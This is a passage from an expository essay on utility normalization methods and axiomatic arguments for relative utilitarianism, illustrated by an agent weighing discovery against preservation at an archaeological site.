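A *normalization* sets the zero and unit of each end's utility so that the ends share a scale. The oldest puts the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 for every end. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version of it for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) compared it with five alternatives, three of them new. The table gives the quantity each method equalises and the weight on discovery (w) it gives for the four options at the site.

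| Method | What it equalises | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range (zero-one) | Best option minus worst | 0.500 | b |
| Mean-min | Average minus worst | 0.476 | b |
| Max-mean | Best minus average | 0.532 | b |
| Variance | Average squared distance from the mean | 0.492 | b |
| Median-deviation | Average distance from the median | 0.496 | b |
| Mean-difference | Average gap between two options | 0.498 | b |

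To apply a method, the agent divides each end's utilities by the quantity in the second column and adds the results. For variance, it instead divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.374 for discovery and 0.362 for preservation. Discovery therefore gets slightly less weight, and w falls just below a half. Option b is best under every method, but only narrowly under mean-min, because c is better whenever w is below 0.474.

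Daniel Hausman argued in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that zero-one is the only correct method for comparing how well different people's preferences are satisfied. Most defenders of the rule had called it fair, but Hausman's argument doesn't appeal to fairness. If utility only represents preference, a person's utility is just a position in that person's ranking. Two people at the bottom of their rankings have no satisfied preferences, so neither can be lower than the other. Anyone who thinks one is lower must have some other quantity in mind, such as happiness. The same goes for two people at the top. The argument requires utilities to have upper and lower limits, because otherwise every position has an infinite distance above and below it.

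Hausman thought the resulting comparisons so implausible that they count against identifying well-being with the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub replied in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note* that the arguments that the zero-one rule is the only method fail. In an online discussion of Hausman's paper, one participant objected that the rule would give a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best the same weight as a human being's.

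Even if Hausman is right, the argument doesn't settle how much weight a single agent must give each end. Someone may want to cure a disease and also want a tidy desk. We might agree that complete satisfaction is the same degree of satisfaction for both ends, but it doesn't follow that the person must care equally about achieving it. Hausman's rule measures how fully an end is satisfied, and the agent still has to decide how much satisfying it matters.

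Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that zero-one scaling isn't uniquely fair, because there are "other systems with comparable symmetry". For example, one could put each person's worst alternative at 0 and make the utilities of all the alternatives add up to 1. When everyone ranks the same number of alternatives, this is mean-min normalization. Andrew Sepielli similarly asked why Lockhart's proposal should equalise the maximum and minimum values and not, for example, the mean and the maximum. That is how max-mean entered the debate. Both Sen and Sepielli were pointing out that the alternatives seemed just as good, not recommending one of them.

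### Equal say

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think we can do better. They judge a normalization by the *principle of equal say*, on which two moral theories should have equal influence over what a person does if the person is equally confident in both. The principle is vague, but they argue it is precise enough to rule out some methods.

Average utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise average well-being, and total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum. We could put them on one scale by assuming that the stakes are equal on both views in a world with a single inhabitant. But in a world of billions, the stakes would then be enormous on the total view and tiny on the average view, so someone nearly certain of the average view would almost always have to follow the total view. If we instead assumed that the stakes were equal in an unimaginably large world,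 the imbalance would be reversed, so both methods seem biased.

Mean-min and max-mean treat mirror-image theories unequally. Suppose that on one theory most options are nearly as good as possible and a few are terrible, while on another most are nearly as bad as possible and a few are wonderful. Giving the two theories equal weight should mean treating the gaps between options as equally large on both. But on the first theory the best option is only slightly better than the average, so max-mean has to stretch that theory's scale a long way to bring this gap to the standard size, which gives the theory far more influence than its mirror image. Mean-min instead favors the second theory, because its worst option is only slightly worse than the average.

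Range normalization treats the mirror images alike, but it fails in the following case. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying. On the absolutist theory, lying and telling the truth are at opposite ends of the range, so range normalization makes the lie as serious as the whole distance between the two utilitarian limits. If a happy life counts as one unit up and a life of agony as one unit down, that distance is 20 billion units. 1% of it is 200 million, so Sophie must tell the truth and let her family die. Even at a credence of 0.000001%, the expected loss from lying would still be 200 units, which is more than the value of most families' lives.

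Variance normalization avoids this result because it depends on where most of the options are. If the absolutist theory puts half of the options at the top and half at the bottom, its range is only two standard deviations. The utilitarian theory puts most options close together, so its standard deviation is a tiny fraction of its range. If that standard deviation is ten lives, a lie counts for as much as 20 lives, or a fifth of a life at 1% credence, so Sophie should lie. Median-deviation and mean-difference normalization also reduce the influence of theories that sort everything into two groups. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord concede that intuitions about cases don't clearly favour any of the three methods.

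### Two derivations of variance normalization

To choose between the remaining methods, they offer two ways to define equal say precisely. The first starts from the idea that a theory has no influence if it gives every option the same value. A theory's influence could then be its distance from the nearest such uniform theory.

To calculate this distance for discovery at the site, we can treat the utilities of the four options, 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. The nearest point with four equal coordinates has 0.6 in each place, because 0.6 is the mean. The straight-line distance between these points is the square root of 0.16 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.36, or about 0.748, which is twice the standard deviation. For a fixed set of options, the distance is always proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances.

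But there are other ways to measure distance. If we add up the absolute differences between coordinates, the nearest uniform point is at the median and the derivation supports median-deviation instead. If we count only the largest difference, it supports range normalization, the method that did badly in Sophie's case. Infinitely many measures lie between these two. Straight-line distance is the only one in the family that treats all directions in the space alike, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that it isn't obviously the correct one here.

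Their second derivation adapts the idea of *voting power*, the probability that one more vote would change the result of an election. Here the extra vote is a tiny increase in the agent's credence in a theory. If two options differ in value by g on that theory, the probability that the increase will reverse the agent's ranking of them is proportional to g, since a larger gap shifts the comparison more. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, we should equalise the average of g over pairs of options across theories, which is what mean-difference normalization does.

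A theory also implies that some decisions matter more than others. If the push reverses the ranking of two options, the gain is g as the theory measures it. The chance of a reversal is proportional to g, so the expected gain is proportional to g². The average squared gap between two options is twice the variance. So if theories have equal say when their expected gains are equal, and the agent measures gains on the same scale it uses to make decisions, only variance normalization gives them equal say. The proof also assumes that the agent starts from a kind of ignorance about how its credence will be divided, so that relabelling the options makes no difference to its expectations.

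MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method that both derivations can support, and because they find the assumptions that lead to it the most natural. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing variance if one has to choose, but they don't show that an agent with another scale is irrational. An agent could measure distance differently, or care about the chance of changing a decision rather than the size of the gain, without making a mistake in logic.

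Coherence can't determine which of these methods to use, since each produces a weighted sum once the scale is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applies variance normalization to a learning agent that must act on several moral theories at once, and notes that the combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The same agent's preferences would also satisfy them with different weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) rejects variance normalization for compromise between separate agents, because it can leave one of them expecting to do worse than with no compromise.

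### Which options should count?

All six methods need a set of options. In Sen's terminology, a *narrow* method uses only the current menu and calculates a new scale for each decision. A *broad* method uses all the options the agent might face and keeps the same scale for every decision.

Narrow methods lose information when there are few options. Suppose only b and d are available at the site. Choosing b over d gains 0.8 of the full range for discovery and loses 0.5 for preservation. A narrow method scores each end's better option 1 and its worse option 0, so with equal weights the two options tie.

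Narrow methods can also produce cycles. The proof by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord uses three moral theories, but we can apply its numbers to an agent that has a third end, public access. The agent has weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and there are three possible projects:

| Project | Discovery (0.4) | Preservation (0.3) | Access (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| r | 2 | 1 | 0 |

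When the menu contains only two projects, every narrow method reduces to a weighted vote. Discovery and access favour q over p, so q wins by 0.7 to 0.3. Discovery and preservation favour r over q, so r also wins by 0.7 to 0.3. But preservation and access favour p over r, so p wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The agent's pairwise choices therefore form a cycle.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, found a further problem. Suppose someone is equally confident in two moral theories and is about to read an argument that will slightly favour one of them. If it favours the first, the choice will be between an option worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and an option worth 4 on both. If it favours the second, the 5 and the 1 will be swapped. Because each choice has only two options, under both narrow range and variance normalization the person should follow whichever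 theory has just gained support, and so take the 5-and-1 option either way. If the argument raises confidence in the favoured theory from 50% to 55%, this plan has an expected value of 3.2 on each theory, while always taking the other option would be worth 4 on each.

An agent that always gives its two ends equal weight avoids the part of this problem that comes from following whichever end is temporarily ahead. But a narrow method would rate the two options on each menu as equally good, so the agent could still take the lopsided one every time. If the two menus were equally likely, it would average 3 for each end when it could have averaged 4.

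Broad methods avoid the cycles and allow some decisions to matter more for one theory than for another. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord think these are good reasons to prefer them. But in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively favoured narrow methods, partly because a person can list the options in front of them but can hardly know how an option compares with every other conceivable one. They also doubted that cyclical choices leave people open to exploitation, although Gustafsson thinks the argument they relied on for this fails. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works, which appeared in the same year, so even careful people who agreed on variance normalization could evidently find it hard to decide which options it should cover.

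### Weighting the possible options

A broad method must also specify how much each possible option counts. Counting options won't work, because there is no fixed number of them. At the site, the agent could seal the ground with turf, gravel or clay. If these are equally good for both ends, it shouldn't matter whether we list them as one option or three. But if we list them separately and recalculate the variances, w falls from 0.492 to 0.467, and variance normalization switches from b to c.

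*Moral Uncertainty* addresses this problem with a *measure*, which gives every option a size. If leaving the site sealed has a size of one quarter, the turf, gravel and clay versions of that option share the quarter, and the variance stays the same. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest taking the sizes from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it gave to different options before it had any evidence. They don't use its current probabilities because the scale would then shift whenever the agent learned something.

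The choice of prior can decide what happens to the site. Imagine an option z, which is not on the menu. The agent could sell the only records of earlier digs to a private collector and use the money to protect part of the site. For discovery this is worth −1, because it loses as much knowledge as full excavation would gain. For preservation it is worth 0.5, the same as b. Suppose the agent's prior gives z a weight of 2% and divides the rest equally among the original four options. If we now calculate the scales over all five, the results are:

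| Method | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Range (zero-one) | 0.333 | d |
| Mean-min | 0.258 | d |
| Max-mean | 0.513 | b |
| Variance | 0.453 | c |
| Median-deviation | 0.470 | c |
| Mean-difference | 0.468 | c |

Nobody has offered the agent z, and it would never choose z over b, which is better for discovery and just as good for preservation. Yet including z changes the choice under five of the six methods. It widens the range of discovery from 1 to 2, so range normalization halves the discovery utilities and the agent leaves the site sealed. The agent would do the same even if z had a prior weight of one in a million. Hausman's version of the rule is similar because it uses a person's ranking of everything they have conceived of. He conceded that this benefits people who are good at imagining misery.

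The result of variance normalization also depends on the size of the prior weight. The agent chooses b if z has a weight below about 0.9%, c if the weight is between about 0.9% and 12.6%, and d if it is higher. Two agents with the same ends, menu and method could therefore treat the site differently because they began with different probabilities for a sale that neither will ever make.

These calculations use the prior to pool all the options, but MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would prefer to calculate the range or variance of each possible menu and then take the average. If z appeared as a fifth option on 2% of menus and the rest contained only the original four, normalizing by either range or variance in this way would again lead to choosing b.

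Gustafsson objects that what a person ought to do now can't plausibly depend on the probabilities they once started with, and he endorses the economist Marcus Pivato's complaint that the measure is an ad hoc addition. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take no position on where the prior comes from. Subjective Bayesians hold that people may rationally start from different probabilities, so for them the prior is just a psychological fact about the person. Broad normalization then makes the weights depend on something that rationality also doesn't determine. Objective Bayesians think facts constrain the prior, and they could say that these facts constrain the weights too, but only if they also defended a particular method.

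The economist Kenneth Arrow had long before called zero-one scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because it depends on options that nobody should choose. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) gives a small example in which changing the costs of one option breaks a tie between two others, and adds that people could exploit this to manipulate a group's decisions. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2026) avoids Arrow's complaint with a seventh method, which measures each person's range only over Pareto-optimal outcomes. It proves that six axioms uniquely determine this scale. At the site, z drops out because b is better for discovery and no worse for preservation, so w returns to 0.5 and the agent chooses b.

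These are two axiomatic arguments for two different scales. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) describes the general difficulty, which is that a common unit makes utilities comparable, but the same preferences can allow several such units, each with its own comparisons. Gonczarowski and Segev assume anonymity, and so do Peitler and Schlag in deriving their normalized sums. Anyone who applies these theorems to a single agent must therefore also show that its ends have to count equally.

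### From moral theories to ends

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest in a footnote that their approach might extend to goods that have no common measure. A government might use it to weigh people's welfare against damage to the environment while giving each value equal consideration. They call this speculative. The mathematics carries over, since the derivations concern sets of numbers and would work as well for the utilities of ends as for the values that moral theories assign. It is less clear that the reasons for giving moral theories equal say also apply to ends.

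People who are unsure which moral theory is true have a reason to be neutral between theories, because they don't want their method to prejudge the answer. The agent at the site already has both discovery and preservation as ends, so it could care about one much more than the other without prejudging anything. It also isn't obvious that an end can be treated unfairly, any more than a theory can.

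Equal say also applies only when two theories have equal credence. If a person is 70% confident in one theory and 30% confident in another, the theories' influence should differ accordingly. An agent's ends don't come with credences, so it needs another source for the weights. Suppose the agent at the site adopts variance normalization over its four options. It could then give each end a weight of 0.5, which leads to b, or give discovery 0.8 and preservation 0.2, which leads to full excavation. Normalization fixes the unit, but by Fallenstein and Stiennon's argument the agent can still get any loudness it likes by changing the weights.

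*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) argues that equal say is a mistake even for moral theories, because it hides differences in what is at stake. Baker imagines someone whose credence is split evenly between Peter Singer's view that we have very demanding duties to help people in need and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion whose main advice is to take it easy. What this person does matters a great deal if Singer is right and hardly at all if the Dudeists are, so most of the person's time and money should presumably go to helping others. But after normalization, Dudeism has as much influence on the decision as Singer's view.

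The same thing could happen to an agent that cares deeply about preservation and only mildly about discovery. If the agent already has preferences about how to trade one against the other, equalising the two would misrepresent what it wants. If it has no such preferences, there is no difference in strength to misrepresent, and normalization would be a reasonable way to decide. But it need not be the only reasonable way, and the agent could decide to care more about preservation without contradicting anything it wanted before.

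Gustafsson argues that the arbitrariness would only move somewhere else if there were, as some philosophers hope, a universal scale on which every moral theory has its own absolute level of importance. There could be two versions of utilitarianism that rank all options identically, with everything mattering twice as much on the second as on the first. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally, so we have no basis for dividing our credence between them. Ends can be doubled in the same way, since an agent could want discovery twice as strongly and still make the same choices whenever discovery was the only thing at stake.

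## Arguments that all ends must count equally

Several economists have proved theorems that would remove this freedom. Each theorem shows that only *relative utilitarianism* satisfies a short list of axioms about combining conflicting preferences. This rule puts each individual's utilities on the zero-one scale and adds them without further weights, so at the site w is 1/2 and the agent chooses the larger partial dig (b). If reason requires the axioms, then premise 3 of the argument from undetermined weights is false.

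### The axiomatizations

The zero-one scale is older than the theorems. According to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited it in 1951 to Abraham Kaplan, apparently after hearing of it in conversation. Arrow's impossibility theorem requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on how each individual ranks those two. This excludes information about intensity, because we can only tell how strongly someone prefers coffee to tea by asking how both compare with other things. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the overall ranking respond to intensity, and proved that relative utilitarianism, which uses the zero-one scale, is the only rule that satisfies the weaker set.

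Other economists reached the same rule in different ways. Karni (1998) based comparisons of people's utilities on an axiom of impartiality. Karni and Weymark (2024) added a similar axiom to Harsanyi's. It applies when two individuals have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries and everybody else is indifferent. Segal (2000), like Karni, considered only one set of individual preferences. According to Peitler and Schlag, Börgers and Choo (2017) put axioms on the rates at which a planner's choices trade one person's normalized utility against another's.

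*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) extends the result to people who disagree about the facts. Such people can favour the same option for incompatible reasons. Suppose a gamble pays out either wine or beer. One person wants wine and is 90% sure of getting it, while another wants beer and is 90% sure of getting that. Both like the gamble, but only one will be pleased with the outcome. Brandl's axioms give this kind of agreement no special weight, and the only rule that satisfies them averages people's beliefs and adds up their 0-to-1 utilities. A single agent has one set of beliefs for all its ends, so in that case the rule is relative utilitarianism.

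### Arrow's conditions at the buried site

Peitler and Schlag's theorems are the easiest to apply to a single agent, because their axioms are simple and the main idea of the proof fits the site almost exactly. They begin with five conditions, which for ends amount to these:

- *Rationality*: the overall ranking satisfies the four axioms of expected utility theory.
- *Pareto*: it satisfies the Pareto condition, for lotteries as well as for guaranteed outcomes.
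- *Anonymity*: swapping which end has which preferences leaves it unchanged.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the ranking of options on the menu does not depend on the ends' preferences about options off the menu.
- *Menu independence*: removing options from the menu does not change the ranking of those that remain.

Peitler and Schlag proved that no rule satisfies all five. To see why, suppose that only full excavation (a) and leaving the site sealed (d) are available, and that the agent ranks a at least as high as d. The conditions then force it to be indifferent between them:

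1. Swap the ends' preferences, so that discovery favours d and preservation favours a. By anonymity, the agent still ranks a at least as high as d.
2. Add a copy of each option, a′ and d′, exactly as good as the original for both ends. By menu independence the ranking of a and d stays the same, and by the Pareto condition each copy ties with its original. So a′ ranks at least as high as d′. Now remove the originals, which does not affect the ranking of the copies.
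3. With a and d off the menu, the ends' preferences about them are irrelevant. Change those preferences so that a is exactly as good as d′ for both ends, and d is exactly as good as a′. Put a and d back and remove the copies. Since d ties with a′ and a ties with d′, the agent must rank d at least as high as a.
4. The changes in steps 1 and 3 cancel out, so discovery favours a again and preservation favours d. The agent must therefore rank d at least as high as a in the original situation. We assumed that it ranks a at least as high as d, so it is indifferent.

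The same steps make the agent indifferent between b and d when only those two are available, because the agent isn't allowed to consider that a would be better than b for discovery. Both ties carry over to the full menu by menu independence, so the agent is indifferent between a, b and d. But a coin toss between a and d has an expected utility of 0.5 for each end, while b has 0.8 for discovery and 0.5 for preservation, so b is better than the toss by the Pareto condition. A coherent agent can't be indifferent between three options and also prefer one of them to a toss between the other two.

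### Two ways to avoid the contradiction

Peitler and Schlag would keep the first three conditions and weaken one of the other two, since both exclude information that can matter. They cite an example by Pearce against independence of irrelevant alternatives. In it, we must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under x, four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. The four prefer x, but we can see how little the extra toy matters to them only by considering options that aren't on offer, such as one in which one of the four dies instead.

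They cite Amartya Sen's example against menu independence, in which someone would take an apple from a fruit basket if there were two but would leave the last one.

We don't have to give up either condition entirely. Peitler and Schlag call an option *comparable* to a set of other options if each individual is indifferent between it and some lottery over the set. The lottery may differ from one individual to another. The imaginary scanner from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem is comparable to the agent's four options, because it is as good as option a for discovery and as good as option d for preservation.

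One theorem weakens menu independence to require only that adding or removing comparable options not change how the rest compare. This avoids the contradiction. Neither b nor d is as good as a for discovery, so a is not comparable to that pair, and a tie between b and d may not hold once a is added. The tie between a and d still holds when b and c are added, because both are comparable to that pair. By Harsanyi's theorem, a has overall utility w and d has 1 − w, so their tie means that w must be 1/2.

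Options a and d are what Peitler and Schlag call *polar* alternatives, each the best for one individual and the worst for everyone else. If a menu has no polar alternatives, Peitler and Schlag add hypothetical ones, show that the planner must be indifferent between them, conclude that the weights are equal, and then remove the added alternatives. The resulting rule, *menu-contingent utilitarianism*, is the narrow version of relative utilitarianism, which takes its zero-one scales from the current menu.

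The other theorem keeps menu independence and weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives. Preferences about unavailable options can now matter, unless those options are comparable to the rest. A nearly identical proof leads to the broad version, *setting-contingent utilitarianism*, which sets its scales using all possible alternatives, available or not. Dhillon and Mertens had arrived at the same rule. Both theorems assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n individuals, or eight for an agent with two ends. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

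The two rules can give very different results, as in Pearce's example. If x and y are the only options, menu-contingent utilitarianism gives each child's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so x wins by four to one and the fifth child dies. Setting-contingent utilitarianism can take unavailable options into account. If death scores 0 for each child and every other outcome in the example scores close to 1, then y totals nearly 5 and x about 4.

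### One person's successive selves

Peitler and Schlag also apply their approach within a single life. Economists often model impatience by assuming that a person gives less weight to everything after the present period. The person may then plan to save next year but change their mind when next year comes, as if each period had a different self with its own preferences. One common measure of the person's overall welfare uses the first self's preferences with the extra impatience removed.

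Peitler and Schlag object that a measure based on the first self can violate the Pareto condition even for someone who never changes their plans. Suppose the first self is indifferent about moving some consumption from the first period to the second. The second self doesn't care about the past and wants more consumption in the second period, while later selves are indifferent. The move is then better for one self and worse for none, but it scores the same as not moving the consumption.

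Peitler and Schlag propose menu-contingent utilitarianism instead, with one normalized utility function for each self. Suppose a person has one unit of money to spend over two periods, the pleasure from spending in a period is the square root of the amount, and the first self counts the second period's pleasure at half its value. The first self would spend 80% in the first period, whereas the second would have preferred to leave everything for the second. If we scale each self's utility from 0 to 1 and add the two, the best plan spends only about 28% in the first period. Peitler and Schlag found that the rule tends to favor later spending in general, because later spending benefits earlier selves, who look forward to it, while earlier spending does nothing for later selves. They acknowledge that this depends on assuming that people are indifferent to their past, and leave open whether that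 assumption is plausible.

This extends relative utilitarianism to conflicts within one person, but it assumes anonymity between selves without arguing for it separately. The assumption is more natural for selves, who have to live with the results of a choice, than for ends such as preserving the site, which do not. Someone who squanders their savings at thirty, for example, may be unfair to the person they will be at seventy.

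### Whether a stable goal requires menu independence

Peitler and Schlag conclude that no single rule is right for every purpose. They recommend menu-contingent utilitarianism for bargaining and setting-contingent utilitarianism for public policy. Governments often decide on one measure after another, and menu independence keeps those decisions consistent.

For an agent combining its ends, the case for menu independence seems stronger. A final goal is a single ranking of outcomes, but menu-contingent utilitarianism gives a different ranking for each menu. At the site, the agent chooses b from the full menu. If someone rules out full excavation, which the agent wasn't going to choose anyway, discovery ranges only from 0 to 0.8 and preservation from 0.5 to 1. On these new scales, b and d each score 1, but the smaller dig (c) scores about 1.11, so the agent switches to c.

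Menus sometimes matter, as they do for the person with the apple. Taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two isn't, so someone who wants to be polite can treat these as different outcomes and keep one stable ranking of them. The dig is different, because option b would uncover and destroy the same things whether or not full excavation was allowed, and neither of the agent's ends concerns whether it was allowed.

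Changing scales can also leave the agent worse off on both discovery and preservation, which is a version of Gustafsson's objection to narrow methods. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face the full menu or a menu of only c and d. On the smaller menu the two options tie, so the agent may choose d. If it also chooses b from the full menu, its expected utilities are 0.4 for discovery and 0.75 for preservation. It could have had 0.45 and 0.76 by choosing c from the full menu and tossing a coin between c and d on the smaller one.

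If a stable goal does require menu independence, setting-contingent utilitarianism is the only one of the two rules left. The agent's goal then depends on which alternatives count as possible. Adding the scanner to the possible alternatives makes no difference, because it is comparable to the existing options. But adding option z, the sale of earlier records, again makes the agent leave the site sealed. Peitler and Schlag's axioms all assume a fixed set of possible alternatives, so they don't connect the ranking for one set with the ranking for a larger one. Under menu independence, the agent's goal doesn't change when the available options change, but it could still change when the agent realises that something worse is possible.

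Peitler and Schlag suggest using the natural bounds of a setting, such as the prices a monopolist could charge without making a loss. They warn that a planner free to tailor the context to each application could justify almost any choice. The natural setting is hard to identify for things an agent wants for their own sake. If it includes everything conceivable, some ends may have no best alternative, since someone who wants to know as much as possible, for example, might always be able to know more. When there are infinitely many alternatives, Peitler and Schlag apply their axioms only to preferences that have both a best and a worst alternative, so the theorem would not cover this person.

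The uniqueness result also depends on which alternatives must make no difference. Dhillon and Mertens require this only of *redundant* alternatives, those for which some single lottery over the others is exactly as good for everyone. The scanner is comparable but not redundant, since no lottery over the four options is as good as the scanner for both ends. Peitler and Schlag show that their own theorems fail if "comparable" is replaced with "redundant", because other rules then satisfy the axioms. One such rule adds 1 to each individual's 0-to-1 utility, finds the lottery that maximises the product of these sums, and weights each individual by their factor in that maximum product. This rule gives discovery a weight of about 0.526 if the only possible alternatives are the four options and mixtures of them, but exactly 0.5 if the scanner is also possible.

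Dhillon and Mertens derive a unique rule from the weaker requirement by adding other axioms, including a continuity axiom. Gonczarowski and Segev scale utilities over Pareto-optimal outcomes only, and they report that relative utilitarianism can satisfy all of their axioms except their version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. A defender of equal weights must therefore justify several fairly technical choices before turning to anonymity.

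### Does anonymity apply to ends?

Without anonymity, the theorems restrict the weights little more than Harsanyi's did. Peitler and Schlag show that an agent could then multiply each 0-to-1 utility by any positive number and still satisfy all the other axioms. Anonymity is also the last step in Brandl's proof, and before that step, individuals can have different weights. So an agent at the site could give discovery a weight of 0.2 or 0.8 and violate only anonymity.

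In this example, anonymity requires the agent to be indifferent between digging up the whole site and leaving it sealed. This seems demanding, since an agent could prefer either option without being obviously confused.

It is also unclear what anonymity means for ends. Two people can swap preferences, because either of them could have had the other's tastes. But if the end of discovery favoured leaving the ground undisturbed, it would no longer be discovery. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued similarly in 1985 that a standard of evaluation cannot "change its mind" about given alternatives. We have to imagine such a change twice in the proof above.

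Hedden and Nebel (2024) discuss Hurley's argument in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, which treats the separate dimensions of concepts such as democracy and welfare like voters. They think the argument isn't a general way out of impossibility theorems, because we may not know how the alternatives compare on each dimension, so we want a method that works however they compare. And the same policy could have had different effects. They also show that one can often rebuild such a theorem using only the actual preferences.

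The same is true of relative utilitarianism, since Karni and Weymark's axiom doesn't involve swapping. It does require two opposed preferences to be equally strong. Deriving relative utilitarianism from it requires measuring strength as a share of the distance between an individual's worst and best alternatives. By that measure, discovery's preference for a over d and preservation's preference for d over a are equally strong, so an agent that cares more about preservation would reject the measure.

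*12 Open Questions about Multidimensional Value* (Muñoz 2024) lists whether the dimensions of value are anonymous as one of its questions. Muñoz suggests that it may have no answer, because a change in a dimension's unit can be offset by a change in its weight. Two models can therefore rank everything identically although only one of them gives the dimensions equal weight. If nothing makes one model correct, then nothing settles whether the dimensions are anonymous. Peitler and Schlag avoid this difficulty because their rule starts from preferences, which don't depend on a choice of unit. But its input therefore includes no information about whether one end matters more than another, so the rule couldn't respond to such a difference if there were one.

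### The objection that only persons can be treated unfairly

Andrew Sepielli objected to Ted Lockhart's zero-one rule for moral theories that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. The same seems true of ends. An agent that gives up discovery for the sake of preservation doesn't wrong discovery, though a planner who ignores someone's preferences may wrong that person.

The best reply is that equal treatment can be defended without appealing to fairness. *Moral Uncertainty* defends giving two theories equal say because, if there is no fact about how they compare, it makes no sense to claim that the stakes are generally higher on one of them. Someone could similarly argue that if discovery and preservation have no common measure, an agent has no grounds for giving either more weight.

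This reply works only if an agent needs grounds for caring more about one thing than another. If reasoning can show that some ends are more important than others, then rationality will often require unequal weights, for instance when someone wants both to cure a disease and to keep a tidy desk. If it can't, as instrumentalists hold, then an agent that simply cares more about the cure, or even about the desk, isn't irrational. To defend anonymity, one would have to hold that reasoning can't show which ends are more important but that it is still irrational to favour any of them. A planner has a motive for accepting such a restriction, because favouring some people disadvantages others, but it is hard to see what motive an agent would have when all the ends are its own.

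### Strength of desire

A more direct objection to equal weights is that people want some things more strongly than others. Hedden and Nebel describe one way to make sense of this. If desires have degrees, and the differences between those degrees can be ordered, then we can meaningfully say how much more a person wants one thing than another. If the agent wanted the site sealed rather than excavated, for the sake of preservation, one and a half times as strongly as it wanted the opposite for the sake of discovery, the weights would be 0.6 for preservation and 0.4 for discovery, and it would choose c.

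Hedden and Nebel are sceptical about comparing different dimensions, and think it makes no sense to compare how much a person knows with how much pleasure they feel. But it seems to make more sense to ask whether the person wants knowledge more than pleasure, since that compares the strengths of two desires.

A relative utilitarian can reply, with Dhillon and Mertens, that the strength of a preference shows only in comparisons with other alternatives, and that the 0-to-1 scale already makes these comparisons. At the site, b beats c on discovery by a fifth of the distance between the worst and best options, and c beats b on preservation by slightly less. The scale ignores any difference in how much the *whole* distance matters for each end, but someone who thinks there is such a difference should say what it consists in. It can't just be that the agent would choose d over a, because that is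 one of the things the agent is trying to decide. If the agent has already decided it, then it has weights and needs no rule to supply them.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* points to a possible source of further evidence. It argues that people's choices contain more information than the standard economic model allows for, because people notice an increase in something only if it is large enough. Suppose the agent could distinguish 20 steps between the worst and best outcomes for preservation, but only 10 for discovery. If every step had the same value, w would be 1/3 and the agent would leave the site sealed. But an agent can notice a difference without caring about it, just as a piano tuner can hear differences in pitch that don't matter to the tuner or anyone else.

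Felt intensity might be better evidence, at least in people, and so might the effort someone is willing to make for an end when nothing else is at stake. These measures can disagree, and a person may think a strong craving deserves less weight than a mild but considered wish. Economists who combine several dimensions of well-being into one index face a similar choice. Decancq and Lugo (2008) compare ways of weighting the dimensions and conclude that the choice of weights reflects important value judgements.

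If strength of desire sets the weights, equal weighting is wrong for most agents. But premise 3 is also doubtful for any agent whose desires have definite strengths, because its psychology would determine how it should combine its ends. This wouldn't support the argument's opponents completely, because two rational agents could both want discovery and preservation, face the same four options, and still have different final goals if one wanted discovery more.

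### Counting ends

Relative utilitarianism gives the same weight to everything on the list of ends, so the result depends on how many items the list has. Suppose the agent lists preservation twice. The total for each option is then its discovery utility plus twice its preservation utility, so w falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Leaving the site sealed now scores 0.667, just ahead of c at 0.653, and the agent's choice changes from b to d. By repeating ends, the agent can justify any of the four options:

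| Times discovery is listed | Times preservation is listed | w | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | d |
| 2 | 3 | 0.400 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | b |
| 3 | 1 | 0.750 | a |

This isn't much of a problem for a planner, who can count people. Two people with identical preferences are still two people, and it seems right to count both. But there is no equally obvious way to count what an agent wants. Muñoz asks whether traditional values such as knowledge and pleasure are single dimensions or cover many. Preservation, for instance, might include wanting to protect the burials and wanting to protect the pottery, and discovery might divide into an interest in what the inhabitants ate and in what they believed. Counting the successive selves raises a similar problem, since a person has twice as many if each period lasts six months instead of a year.

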